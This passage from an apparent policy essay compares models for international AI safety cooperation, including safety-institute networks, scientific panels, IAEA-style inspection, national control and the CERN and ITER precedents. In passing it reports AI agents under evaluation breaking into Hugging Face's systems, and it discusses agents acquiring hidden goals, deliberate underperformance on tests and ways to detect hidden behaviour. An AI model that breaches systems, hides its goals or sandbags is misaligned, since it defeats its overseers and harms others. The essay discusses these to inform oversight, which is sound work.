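The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and tools. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold test protocols, benchmarking tools and results. This is close to what supporters of common reporting had asked for. But the text does not define "non-sensitive" or set a date for the repository, so a government could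 probably publish little and still comply.

The Declaration gives the Network a minor part. The signatories "recognize the role" that it and other existing networks can play in making methods and results easier to compare and more accessible to countries in different regions. They did not ask it to run the repository or write the format, and they gave it no money.

Developers promised to disclose what their models can do and the risks they know of. They also promised mechanisms to shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use. They made a weaker promise on outside testing, which was to support qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", in keeping with existing practices and arrangements. This promise gave no new access to an institute that had no access to a model on 8 November.

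The Dutch list has nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia). The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) contains an earlier list of six governments and ten companies, including Sakana AI, and a note that the declaration remains open to new endorsements.

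Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, though. Only four of the Network's ten members are on the Dutch list: Britain, Canada, France and Japan. Britain's signature is a small change in position, since it had joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris AI summit statement in February 2025.

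CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power, and Stanciuc noted that it sets no shared limits on risk. Both points are fair. The signatories could publish comparable results and still disagree about whether a model is too dangerous to release.

### Whether a voluntary network can oblige anyone to act

The complaint about Paris applies to the Network too. Its members can agree on how to test a model, but they cannot force a company to hand one over or a government to share its findings, and they cannot stop a release. Adan, Guest and Araujo, who support the Network, acknowledged in 2024 that it has no means of promoting compliance.

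Members have also been free to leave the work to others. The American institute did not take part in the third joint exercise, according to Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) calls the Network's coordinating function "increasingly nominal" after the American withdrawal from joint testing. That is too harsh a description of the Network's work on methods, because the American institute hosted the San Diego meeting and the Network has since completed its guidance. It is more accurate for testing, where the home government of the largest developers can stay away without penalty.

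Belfield replies that the Network does not need powers of its own. If the institutes agree on the best way to evaluate a risk and their governments write it into domestic rules, it becomes a standard that companies have to meet. In 2024, CSIS similarly suggested that the AI Office might draw on the Network's work for the codes of practice it had to write for frontier developers. The Paris signatories likewise promised to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. A treaty body with powers would, in any case, need the consent of the governments that declined to sign a voluntary declaration.

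This answers much of the objection. A company that wants European customers has to follow European law wherever its offices are, so a method that starts as advice from ten institutes can end up being enforced with fines. But this works only where a government passes such a law, and most members' institutes can still test only with companies' permission. It also puts pressure only on companies. If the US government tells its institute to keep a finding secret, no European or Japanese rule will make it public.

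## The case for a panel that assesses the evidence, like the IPCC

An assessment panel like the IPCC only summarises published research, so it can start work without power over companies or access to their models. People proposed one for AI before any safety institute opened. Frazier cites Nicolas Miailhe's 2018 call for an intergovernmental panel and a plan for an International Panel on AI Safety, which Mustafa Suleyman, now Microsoft's AI chief, and others published in October 2023.

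Frazier thinks such a panel is more feasible than a CERN for AI, largely because it costs less. The IPCC's budget is small, and most of it pays for flights to meetings. Experts on an AI panel would meet at fixed intervals, agree on what current systems can do and how dangerous they are, and go back to their jobs. This suits a field whose researchers already work in many countries and companies. Governments would also keep their chips, staff and secrets. Frazier expects plans for a shared laboratory to fail because they would require governments to give these up.

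The panel's main benefit would be to give governments a common account of the facts before they negotiate. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024), a Carnegie Endowment paper, describes shared scientific understanding as necessary but not sufficient for progress on climate change, biodiversity and radiation. A common account would most help governments that cannot test models themselves. The UN estimates that 118 countries have no part in the main discussions of AI governance, and the institutes' Network has ten members.

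Frazier is more critical of the IPCC's funding. About twenty-five countries contribute voluntarily, and when the first Trump administration stopped contributing in 2017, the IPCC lost $2 million, nearly half of its yearly operating costs. Its authors are unpaid, and some have called the work "intense, stressful, and unsustainable". AI experts have better-paid work available, and an AI panel would need them more often, because a report every six or seven years would be too infrequent to be useful. Frazier therefore expects that an AI panel would have to spend money to recruit and keep experts. Even with that expense, a panel would cost far less than a laboratory.

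### A scientific report or a political one

A panel's designers must decide whether governments should approve what it writes. Governments approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line. This takes a long time and can soften the findings, but a government that has accepted a sentence cannot easily dispute it later. Frazier writes that American officials did not want to leave the assessment of climate science to an international body made up mainly of scientists. He thinks governments are more likely to act on research if they have had some control over it.

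Pouget and colleagues concluded that no single report could be quick, rigorous and politically accepted, so they recommended two. The UN would run a slow, broad process like the IPCC's, in which governments and scientists would write together about the benefits of AI as well as its risks. A separate group of independent academics would report at least once a year on the risks of advanced AI. They could address uncertain questions, such as forecasts, that governments might otherwise dispute. The UN could draw on their report, but neither group would have to wait for the other.

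They considered three hosts for the independent report: the institutes' Network, the OECD and the International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies. They rated the Network highly for its ability to withstand political disputes, because it was small, friendly and technical, but poorly for global inclusion. The first rating now looks generous, because the American institute has changed so much since 2024.

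### The International AI Safety Report

The independent report already existed in an early form. At the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, the British government commissioned a review of research on advanced AI, with the support of twenty-eight countries and the EU. It chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to lead it. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025, and the latest full edition in February 2026. Bengio's team also published two shorter updates in late 2025, because yearly reports were too infrequent to keep up with frontier models.

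Governments can comment on the report but cannot rewrite it. According to Pouget and colleagues, Britain alone set the procedures for the first edition and gave Bengio full editorial control. Representatives of thirty countries, the EU and the UN sat on an advisory panel that read drafts and could record dissent. In a recorded dissent, the Irish representative objected that the general tone was "excessively negative".

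The British institute hosted the work and provided its secretariat. Pouget and colleagues thought the secretariat's technical knowledge helped greatly and that the UN would struggle to match it. But the writers used only published sources, which did not have to be peer reviewed, and had no way to include classified or proprietary data. So the institute could help the writers understand the field, but could not share what it had learned in confidence from unreleased models.

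### The UN's scientific panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is newer and has a wider remit. According to Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025), both critics and supporters quickly called it an "IPCC for AI". Like the IPCC, it summarises research without recommending policy, but its relationship with governments is quite different.

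Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. There were more than 2,600 candidates, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. The United States and China have two members each, so Chinese researchers take part even though China is outside the institutes' Network.

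The UN General Assembly had created the panel without a vote, but the United States objected to the appointments. The Philippine newspaper Inquirer quoted an American representative who complained of "the nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members, and said that her government would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies". The panel has no authority over AI, but the objection makes it less likely that the government with the most influence over frontier developers will accept the panel's account of the facts.

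Governments cannot change the panel's text, but they can question its co-chairs, Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, in the General Assembly up to twice a year. During the negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to have a limited role in guiding the panel, while richer countries opposed any channel of influence, according to Tony Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI before he joined the Council on Foreign Relations. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a middle option, an advisory council that would review the annual report to give it more political legitimacy. The final resolution does not include such a council.

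The UN thus chose roughly what Pouget and colleagues had advised against, a panel of scientists inside the UN without the political backing that governments' involvement can bring. There are now two reports by independent experts and none that governments have approved. Bengio leads one and co-chairs the other, and the UN panel cites the 2026 safety report for some of its central claims, so agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than it may seem.

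Keeping governments out has let the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI work quickly. It first met in March 2026, held more than 60 online meetings, and published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July. Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, reported that the panel's co-chairs described the report as a common baseline for governments everywhere. A few days later, governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting. They discussed the report's findings there in four groups of topics, according to the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. It is too early to tell whether the report changed any government's position. The next annual report is due before the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

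Speed has also left some things unsettled. Oweke points out that the founding resolution contains no detailed rules of procedure, so the panel's leaders have to write the rules as well as apply them. Four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, although all members must disclose conflicts of interest. The panel relies on voluntary contributions, as the IPCC does, and Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund funded its first report.

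The safety institutes have no formal role in the panel. UN agencies supply its secretariat, and it may consult outside experts informally. In its July report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) lists the institutes' Network among the forums where governments, developers and scientists already talk, and describes each forum as "thematic, partial and ad hoc". The panel also suggests that new national and regional institutes could help countries that lack the staff to govern AI.

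### Evidence that a panel cannot get

Climate scientists publish most of what they know, so the IPCC's authors can find it. But much of the evidence on frontier AI is in unreleased models and unpublished tests. The UN panel has a mandate to analyse "existing research" and cannot demand a model or a test result from anyone.

The panel acknowledges that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mainly receive the data developers choose to share. Developers also set the risk thresholds at which they restrict a model, and nobody outside verifies them. A panel can usefully report this to 193 governments, but they will then know only that the evidence is poor.

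The panel reports that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make a dangerous biological agent, and that the actual extent of the danger remains poorly understood. The panel cannot settle this question by reading more papers. An institute or a developer has to run studies in which people attempt relevant tasks with and without a model's help. Some of the results would be too sensitive to publish, and the panel's mandate excludes military uses of AI altogether.

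Published evidence also goes out of date. The panel cites a study that found that the length of certain software tasks AI systems can complete was doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks would be three to eight times as long by the next report, a year later. The panel can partly address this by issuing thematic briefs at any time.

The panel's first brief, published on 21 September 2026, covered an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel could respond within about two months because much of the evidence was already public, including an investigation that METR, an independent evaluator, had published in August. Most of what happens inside AI developers has no comparable public record.

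Experts disagreed about what the incident meant. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI announced the brief in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), where it said the immediate lesson is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. The panel worries more that agents can acquire their own goals from the way developers now train them, and then hide what they do. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) replied that the panel had treated a company's failure of oversight as a technical mystery. They also criticised the panel's opacity and choice of case.

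The criticism is somewhat overstated, because the panel had not ignored OpenAI's lapses, but the choice of emphasis matters for policy. Governments should pay for alignment research if training is the main problem, and hold companies liable if carelessness is. Both explanations could be true, and finding out how much each contributed would probably require rerunning the agents with different training and different safeguards. OpenAI could do that, and so could an institute if OpenAI gave it unusually deep access, but a panel could only ask for it to be done.

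### What a panel could do for joint research

The institutes could pass some of the missing evidence to a panel. Pouget and colleagues suggest using trusted intermediaries between companies and scientists, and think safety institutes are well placed to do this. An intermediary would collect test results and data on how people use a model, then remove or aggregate commercially sensitive information before publication. Companies might cooperate if the law required them to report or protected those that did. The role would be harder for the EU's AI Office because it regulates the companies.

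Combining results makes them harder to check, though. If a panel learns only that most of the models in a group refused dangerous requests, it cannot tell whether one institute tried harder than another to get round the safeguards. It would need at least the test settings, and perhaps permission for a few members to see the full results.

The UN's committee on the effects of atomic radiation, UNSCEAR, may be a better precedent than the IPCC for this narrow task. Governments give it data and review its drafts, but do not approve its reports. Pouget and colleagues doubt that this model would suit AI in general, because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee has only thirty-one member countries. Those are good reasons not to use it for a worldwide report on topics from jobs to child safety, but they matter less for a small group that compares test results from ten institutes and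 would get its evidence from governments anyway.

Such a group could look for results that disagree. The UN panel has a mandate to record scientific disagreements, and its July report gives an example from economics. One study found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by about 15 percent relative to others, while Danish data showed almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The panel takes this as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. That may be right, but the American figure covers only young workers, which could explain some of the difference. Similarly, if two institutes gave one model different scores, they may have tested different versions, allowed different amounts of computing, or differed in skill at eliciting the model's abilities. A panel could identify the most likely cause and ask both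 institutes to repeat the test with one setting changed.

A panel could also help the institutes decide what to study. The UN panel already publishes a list of questions it cannot answer confidently, including biological misuse and whether existing governance measures work. Each institute could take one, as some have done with the Network's open questions about method. The list would have to be more specific than "biological misuse", because an institute needs to know which experiment would change the panel's assessment.

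Alignment research suits a panel better than evaluation does, because researchers publish more of it and it goes out of date more slowly. The UN panel reports that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are still underdeveloped, and discusses two ways of detecting hidden behaviour. One is to read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which helps only if that reasoning is legible and reflects how the model reached its answer. The other is to train a detector on the model's internal activity to predict, for example, whether it is being honest. Outsiders can check such a detector on a closed model only if the developer gives them access to that activity. If a panel with Chinese, American and European members explained why ordinary access is not enough, an institute could cite it when asking for this access.

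## The case for inspection powers or national control instead of joint research

Most people who propose a laboratory, a stronger network or a panel assume that governments need to learn more about AI together. Some critics think governments already know enough to set limits and should build a body that can enforce them, usually modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Other critics, especially in the American government, want each country to govern its own AI and choose its own partners, which would keep the most sensitive testing under national control.

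### Limits before laboratories

People who call a CERN for AI a distraction usually believe that a catastrophe could come within a few years and that enforcement and political will are scarcer than research. If they are right, a laboratory that takes years to build is a poor use of diplomats' time. They want governments to agree now on "red lines", meaning things no developer may build or let a model do, and then to create an international body to check compliance.

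Companies have already accepted part of the principle. At the Seoul summit in 2024, sixteen of them promised to publish the thresholds at which they would consider an unmitigated risk intolerable. But each company sets its own thresholds and can change them. A treaty would apply to all of them, so no company could justify going ahead by saying that a competitor would.

The history of nuclear arms control is closer to inspectors first and agreement second, the reverse of what supporters often say. Governments founded the IAEA in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) followed in 1968. As Belfield points out, the agency did not have its model agreement on inspections until the early 1970s. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better example, because it banned the weapons and created the inspectorate in one treaty, but it took about twelve years to negotiate. Neither precedent is encouraging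 for someone who thinks there are only a few years left.

### Belfield's four institutions

Belfield's plan is more gradual. He proposes national regulation of frontier AI, an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA, an agreement on chip exports modelled on the NPT, and a partnership of American and allied governments and companies to train frontier models.

The national rules would be based on computing power, because regulators can know in advance how much a company plans to use. They often cannot tell what a model can do until it has been trained, and by then it may have been stolen. Companies would have to report any training run above a threshold (Belfield uses 10²⁶ operations). Later they might also need a risk assessment, and eventually permission to start the run. Regulators could also hold back a finished model until independent evaluators had tested it.

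The International AI Agency would make these national rules consistent and check whether companies and countries followed them. Like the IAEA, it would also help its members do research and share the benefits, which would give countries without frontier developers a reason to join. Belfield thinks it could grow out of the Network and adopt the institutes' agreed methods as its standards. The agency would then compare companies' promises with their publications and independent testers' findings.

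Monitoring the chips would come later. An auditor could send a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that failed to answer in time might be in use for an undeclared training run. The auditor would not learn what the chip was computing. Human inspectors would mainly check a few racks for tampering. Belfield keeps the inspections narrow because broader ones have met resistance in the past. Soviet objections to on-site visits delayed arms control during the Cold War, and in the 1990s American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets.

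The chip agreement would give the agency leverage, because members would sell large quantities of the best AI chips only to countries that met its standards. Very few companies make these chips or the machines used to produce them, and stockpiles soon become obsolete, so a country that lost access would fall behind. Belfield estimates that fewer than 1 in 400,000 chips are the most advanced AI chips, so the rule would not affect ordinary electronics. He expects some smuggling and resentment from excluded countries. He also thinks the agency would probably start among American allies, without China.

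The fourth institution is itself a joint project, similar to Brundage's plan to merge the leading developers' work. Belfield therefore accepts pooling work, but he would add rules that also bind everyone outside the project.

### The September 2026 Call

In September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland persuaded other governments to endorse part of this programme. The President of Finland published their statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), on 21 September. The signatories want mandatory testing before companies deploy a model, and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that countries in every region have access to "trusted evaluation". They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification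 and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

Twenty countries and the European Commission signed at the launch. By the next day, when the Dutch government released the statement, 21 countries and the Commission had signed, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The article listed the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India among the non-signatories. Britain's absence was a little odd, since its prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency. Five of the Network's ten members signed at the launch: Australia, Canada, the EU, Kenya and Singapore.

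The Call is much weaker than a proposal for an IAEA. It addresses its demand for mandatory testing to companies and names no authority that would require the tests. "Enable verification" could mean sending inspectors into a data centre or only publishing advice on how to check a company's claims. Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, responded to the Call in *We must pressure AI companies* (2026) by demanding immediate limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable AI systems.

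The signatories also lack most of the leverage in Belfield's plan. He names the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea as the places that matter most for advanced chips, and only the Netherlands was on the launch list. The signatories could still require tests of any model sold in their markets, and the EU already has some of the necessary powers. But the signatories could not stop a company from training a dangerous model in the United States and using it there.

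Some of the absent powers are more resistant than others. China is not opposed to international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). Two days after the Call, the heads of major AI firms asked the UN to regulate their technology, as AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reported. The Paris Declaration, which Britain, France and Japan signed in November, describes the Call as part of the groundwork for cooperation but does not propose a new institution, according to the version from the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

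### What an inspector would measure

The main reply to advocates of inspection is that inspectors need something to measure. Nuclear inspectors can weigh and account for material, and the IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. A treaty could similarly limit computing power, because auditors can count chips and the hours they run. But governments care about computing power mainly because it indicates what a model will be able to do. To enforce a ban on models that can run a cyberattack without help, inspectors would need a test for that ability whose results every party accepts.

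Belfield assumes that progress will continue to come largely from bigger training runs, and says his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms or new ways of spreading out the work changed this. The assumption looks weaker than it did in 2024. American export controls are meant to keep the best chips out of China, yet Chinese open models were only months behind the leading closed ones in the British institute's cyber tests. Developers also now release successors to their models within months, whereas Belfield expected big jumps every one to two years, which would have left inspectors plenty of time between them.

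A limit on computing power would therefore need regular revision, and someone would have to test models above and below it to decide where to set it. Belfield more or less accepts this. Critics of an IAEA for AI object that states do not agree on the danger as they did about nuclear weapons in 1957, and he answers that evaluations will produce the missing evidence. His answer is sensible, but it makes the agency depend on the safety institutes' research from the beginning.

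Belfield is more convincing in answering the objection that inspectors cannot find software. Training a frontier model takes a huge building full of scarce chips, which is easier to find than a file. But once training is finished, anyone with the weights can copy them, and an inspector cannot recall a model that its developer has already given away. Critics have also called the IAEA a failure. Belfield says most assessments are favourable, though North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later. Inspectors can warn other governments, but those governments still have to decide what to do.

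Advocates of red lines are right that limits should not wait until the science is finished. Governments could require companies to report large training runs and serious incidents without any new research, and they might never act if they insisted on perfect tests. The argument that research can wait until inspectors are in place is weaker, because an inspector with a bad test could certify a dangerous model as safe.

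An inspection agency would still give the institutes a lot of joint work. They would have to agree on tests for each forbidden capability and learn to recognise a model that underperforms on purpose. Engineers would have to make remote monitoring of chips reliable enough for governments that distrust each other.

Regulators would also need alignment research. Belfield suggests that a company might have to submit a structured argument that a planned training run is acceptably safe, as the builder of a nuclear power station does. Through its work on debate, the British institute is trying to find out what such an argument would need for one kind of AI system. Without more of this research, regulators would have to either refuse permission indefinitely or grant it on poor evidence. The same problem would arise with a pause, since governments would need a way to judge when to end it.

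### Testing as a national security matter

President Trump said in a speech on 22 September that the United States "totally rejects" any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He said he would not stifle AI, which he described as bigger than the industrial revolution, and that his government would watch it through the Department of Justice.

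Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told the UN Security Council that the United States was already taking steps to keep AI progress safe, and that he saw no reason to pause development or restrict it through new global bodies. He said countries should instead make their own arrangements for understanding and using AI, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*.

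The United States still wants to work with other countries. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that in June Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, criticised governments that try to control every layer of their technology supply at home, and that he wanted partnerships among free-market economies. The American institute also remains in the Network. NIST was pleased to report that the Network's February consensus on methods reflected much of the institute's own work, including its draft guidance on benchmarks. American officials seem happy for other countries to adopt American methods, as long as nobody else gets authority over American companies.

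Trump, Kratsios and Helberg were talking about regulation, and a government could reject a global regulator and still test models with foreign partners. The argument for keeping the tests national too is mostly about secrecy. Even supporters of the Network accept secrecy as a reason to restrict tests for biological weapons. Attackers can also learn from detailed results which safeguards fail. Belfield lists Chinese espionage among the reasons to expect an agency without China, and thinks companies may need help from their own country's intelligence services to protect models from foreign states.

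Speed is another argument for national control. If testers find something alarming in the week before a release, their own government can call the company, warn power grid operators and use its police powers. An international body would first have to work out which members it could tell.

Britain's agreement with Norway is an example of admitting partners one at a time. On 12 November 2026 the two governments signed a non-binding statement of intent in Oslo, under which AI Norway, a government hub, would seek closer cooperation with the British institute on testing models and assessing their risks. They plan to follow it with a more specific memorandum, according to Xinhua's *Norway, Britain agree to deepen AI cooperation* (2026). The UK Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also covers computing and defence. Norway is not in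 the Network, and its prime minister is the first signatory of the September Call. It apparently sees no contradiction between asking for an international institution and making its own arrangements in the meantime.

### Who would be left without evidence

National control protects people only if the government in charge tests well and acts on what it finds. To protect foreign partners, that government must also warn them in time. It is doubtful whether the United States currently meets these conditions, because its institute is small and no longer publishes its research. A government with power over developers can also hinder its allies' tests, as the White House did this autumn with its request to developers.

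Separate national programmes would repeat much of each other's work, though some repetition is useful as a check. Arranging partnerships in pairs would also be slow. Ten institutes would need 45 agreements for each to work with all the others, and every pair would have to settle how to protect secrets and report results. In practice, governments would never make most of these agreements, because they would choose partners with good intelligence, skilled staff or something else to trade.

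That would leave most countries without independent evidence about systems their citizens already use. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said on the day of Trump's speech that the countries leading in AI must share information about emerging safety risks. The signatories of the Call likewise asked for trusted evaluation in all regions. Other countries could read the results that the testing governments and companies chose to publish, but a Kenyan official would have no way to ask for a missing one.

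Institutes could still do some joint research under national control. They could test open-weight models together without asking a developer's permission, although they might keep the most dangerous findings to themselves. They could also work together on statistical methods, common report formats and tests in more languages. Small groups with established intelligence ties could share classified tests.

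Alignment research would probably suffer least because it depends less on unreleased models. A government has a selfish reason to share methods that help a rival control its AI. But a company or government might prefer to keep a method to itself if it also makes a model more useful.

Robert Trager and colleagues have proposed an International AI Organisation that would combine national testing with some outside checking. As Belfield describes it, the organisation would certify countries, whereas the agency he proposes would monitor companies and data centres directly. The plan draws partly on civil aviation, where an international organisation audits how well each state oversees its airlines. Under such a system, the United States could test American models itself, and other governments would get some assurance that it was doing so properly. The auditors would need a standard for competent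 testing, which the institutes could write together without seeing one another's secrets. But the United States would have to let outsiders judge its testers, and the administration's speeches in September give little reason to expect that it would.

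## How the four projects divided their work

Partners in joint research have to decide who does which part, how to check the work, and what to do when two parts don't fit. CERN, ITER, the Human Genome Project and the IPCC made these decisions very differently, and not all of them did it well.

### CERN's accelerators and the ATLAS detector

CERN's own staff build and run the accelerators, which produce particle collisions. Physicists from universities and national institutes form large groups, called collaborations, that design, build and operate the detectors, which record the collisions. Christopher Llewellyn Smith, CERN's director-general in the 1990s, describes this arrangement in Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of essays on older international bodies. About 3,400 fellows and permanent staff serve more than 13,000 visiting physicists, who build many of the detector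 parts at their home institutions and ship them to Geneva.

CERN controls both the money and the design for its accelerators. Member states pay in cash, and CERN buys parts by competitive tender. Its largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), needed 1,232 main bending magnets, which CERN ordered from three companies, one each in France, Germany and Italy. CERN was responsible for the design, supplied all three companies with the superconducting cable and other critical parts, and tested every magnet after delivery, so the companies had little room to build different magnets.

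Governments mostly leave these technical decisions alone. CERN's convention forbids the director-general to take instructions from any government. Llewellyn Smith counts only one major review of the laboratory's management, in the 1980s, when Britain was thinking of leaving. He contrasts this with the American Superconducting Super Collider, whose historians partly blame its failure on almost constant reviews by the Department of Energy. But he arranged an external review of the LHC's novel magnets before CERN's members approved the project, although the governing council had not asked for one.

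CERN's detectors are a better example of divided work. ATLAS, one of the two that found the Higgs boson, is 46 metres long and weighs about 7,000 tonnes. Roughly 3,000 scientists from some 180 institutions sign its papers. The collaboration submitted a letter of intent in 1992 and a full technical proposal in 1994, and a committee of outside experts reviewed both. CERN approved construction in 1996 and capped its cost, and the committee then reviewed a separate design report for each major system. The funding agencies therefore knew fairly precisely what they were paying for when they signed a memorandum of understanding in 1998.

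The memorandum lists which institutions will deliver which parts and how much each part counts towards a country's share. It is not legally binding, so nobody can sue an institution that fails to deliver. But the institution's physicists would have to face colleagues they expect to work with for decades, and its funding agency would have to explain the failure to the other agencies, which meet twice a year.

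Some parts of ATLAS were easy to divide. One of its calorimeters, which measure particle energy, consists of three cylinders of 64 wedges each. A laboratory at Dubna in Russia assembled the wedges for the central cylinder, and laboratories in Barcelona and near Chicago each assembled those for one of the outer cylinders. The silicon tracker nearer the centre was more delicate. Groups in Japan, Scandinavia, Britain and the United States built the 2,112 modules of its central section, and every module had to pass the same electrical and mechanical tests.

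The leaders of ATLAS have less authority than managers at an engineering company. Each institution has one vote on a Collaboration Board, which decides policy and elects a spokesperson to lead the experiment. The spokesperson cannot dismiss a professor in Tokyo or redirect a German grant. An executive board that includes the leaders of the main systems manages the work from week to week. A technical coordinator at CERN tracks the space each part may occupy and runs the installation. A group that needs a few more centimetres for its cables must negotiate with the coordinator and the groups responsible for adjacent parts.

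When two groups wanted different technologies for the same part of the ATLAS detector at CERN, they had to argue their cases in front of colleagues who worked on the rest of it. This took an enormous number of meetings. *Justification and Interlaced Knowledge at ATLAS, CERN* (Tuertscher, Garud and Kumaraswamy, 2014) found that people who repeatedly had to justify their choices to outsiders learned a good deal about each other's components, which later helped them notice when a change in one part would cause trouble in another.

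The physicists had a strong reason to sit through them, because each needed the whole detector to work. A perfect calorimeter is useless for physics if the tracker fails, and ATLAS lists all its qualified members on its papers, whichever part they built. In 2004, four years before the LHC started, the physicists also tested the parts together by putting a slice of every main system into a particle beam at CERN and recording data from all of them at once.

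### ITER's domestic agencies

ITER also has a central organisation and parts from all over the world, but most of the money is held outside the central organisation. According to ITER's *2015 Annual Report*, the central ITER Organization is responsible for the overall design, licensing, construction and eventual operation of the reactor. Each of the seven members funds its parts through its own procurement body, called a domestic agency, which is legally independent of the ITER Organization.

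In *Nuclear physics pull together for fusion* (2015), Bernard Bigot, then ITER's new director-general, described how the project's parts are made. The central organisation and a domestic agency sign an arrangement that sets out the technical specifications. The agency invites bids and chooses a company to build the part, which the central organisation must then assemble with the other members' parts. Members chose this system so that each would gain experience of fusion engineering, and it does spread jobs among them and train specialists in each.

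ITER's members divide some of the work very finely. *Fusion Energy*, a 2014 report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, lists twelve kinds of hardware that the United States has to supply. They include the entire central magnet system, 15 percent of the measuring instruments, 75 percent of the plant's steady-state electrical network, and 8 percent of the conductor for another set of magnets. Any member except the European Union may leave after ten years, but it still owes the full cost of the components assigned to it.

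Bigot's main example of what went wrong is the vacuum vessel, a steel ring six storeys tall that will hold the burning fuel. When he wrote, European companies were to make seven of its nine sectors and South Korean companies two, while Russia and India supplied other parts of the vessel. The Europeans and Koreans used their own manufacturing methods and worked to different tolerances. Both had to build mock-ups and prove their processes, so the members paid for this work twice. Any change to a sector also affected the components around it, and the resulting negotiations between the central organisation, the agencies and their suppliers had already cost tens of millions of euros. Llewellyn Smith also criticises splitting large components between countries, because every supplier has its own set-up costs.

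Changes were slow mainly because somebody had to pay for them. Robert Iotti, the chairman of ITER's governing council, explained in Physics Today's *New ITER head is confident the fusion energy project will succeed* (2015) that advances in physics sometimes meant altering a component after its design was complete. The agency making it might be entitled to compensation from all the members, but another member might deny that the change was necessary, and the argument could last for months. According to Bigot in Nuclear Engineering International, members discussed one technical question for six years without an answer, which held up the work that depended on it. He said the project had confused finding the best technical solution with sharing the cost.

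The people who might have settled these arguments had divided loyalties. A deputy director-general from a different member headed each large department of the central organisation, and also officially represented that member. Department heads could therefore be deciding whether their own government should pay more.

### The 2013 management assessment

ITER's founding agreement requires an outside assessment of its management every two years. William Madia, a former director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, led the third assessment with two other Americans, according to Fusion Power Associates' *ITER Council Focuses on Management* (2014). Madia's team wrote in its summary, "The project is in a malaise and could drift out of control." Someone leaked the summary to the *New Yorker*, which published it.

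The team called ITER's leadership weak and thought it lacked urgency. Bigot quotes them as calling decision-making at the centre "ill-defined and poorly implemented". They also found that the central organisation and the domestic agencies worked largely independently and did not see that each needed the other to succeed. ITER had no realistic schedule. The machine was still officially due around 2019 or 2020, but most people involved expected it in about 2023, and even that has turned out to be far too early.

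Madia's team made eleven recommendations, including a new director-general with experience of managing large projects, fewer senior managers, less bureaucracy, stronger systems engineering (making separately designed parts work together) and a credible schedule. Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* (2014) reported that an Indian team had already raised many of the same problems in 2011. Iotti said that the difference this time was the governing council's attitude. By then, American senators were also threatening to withdraw US funding. At a special meeting in February 2014, the council unanimously approved reforms in response to every recommendation (ITER, 2014).

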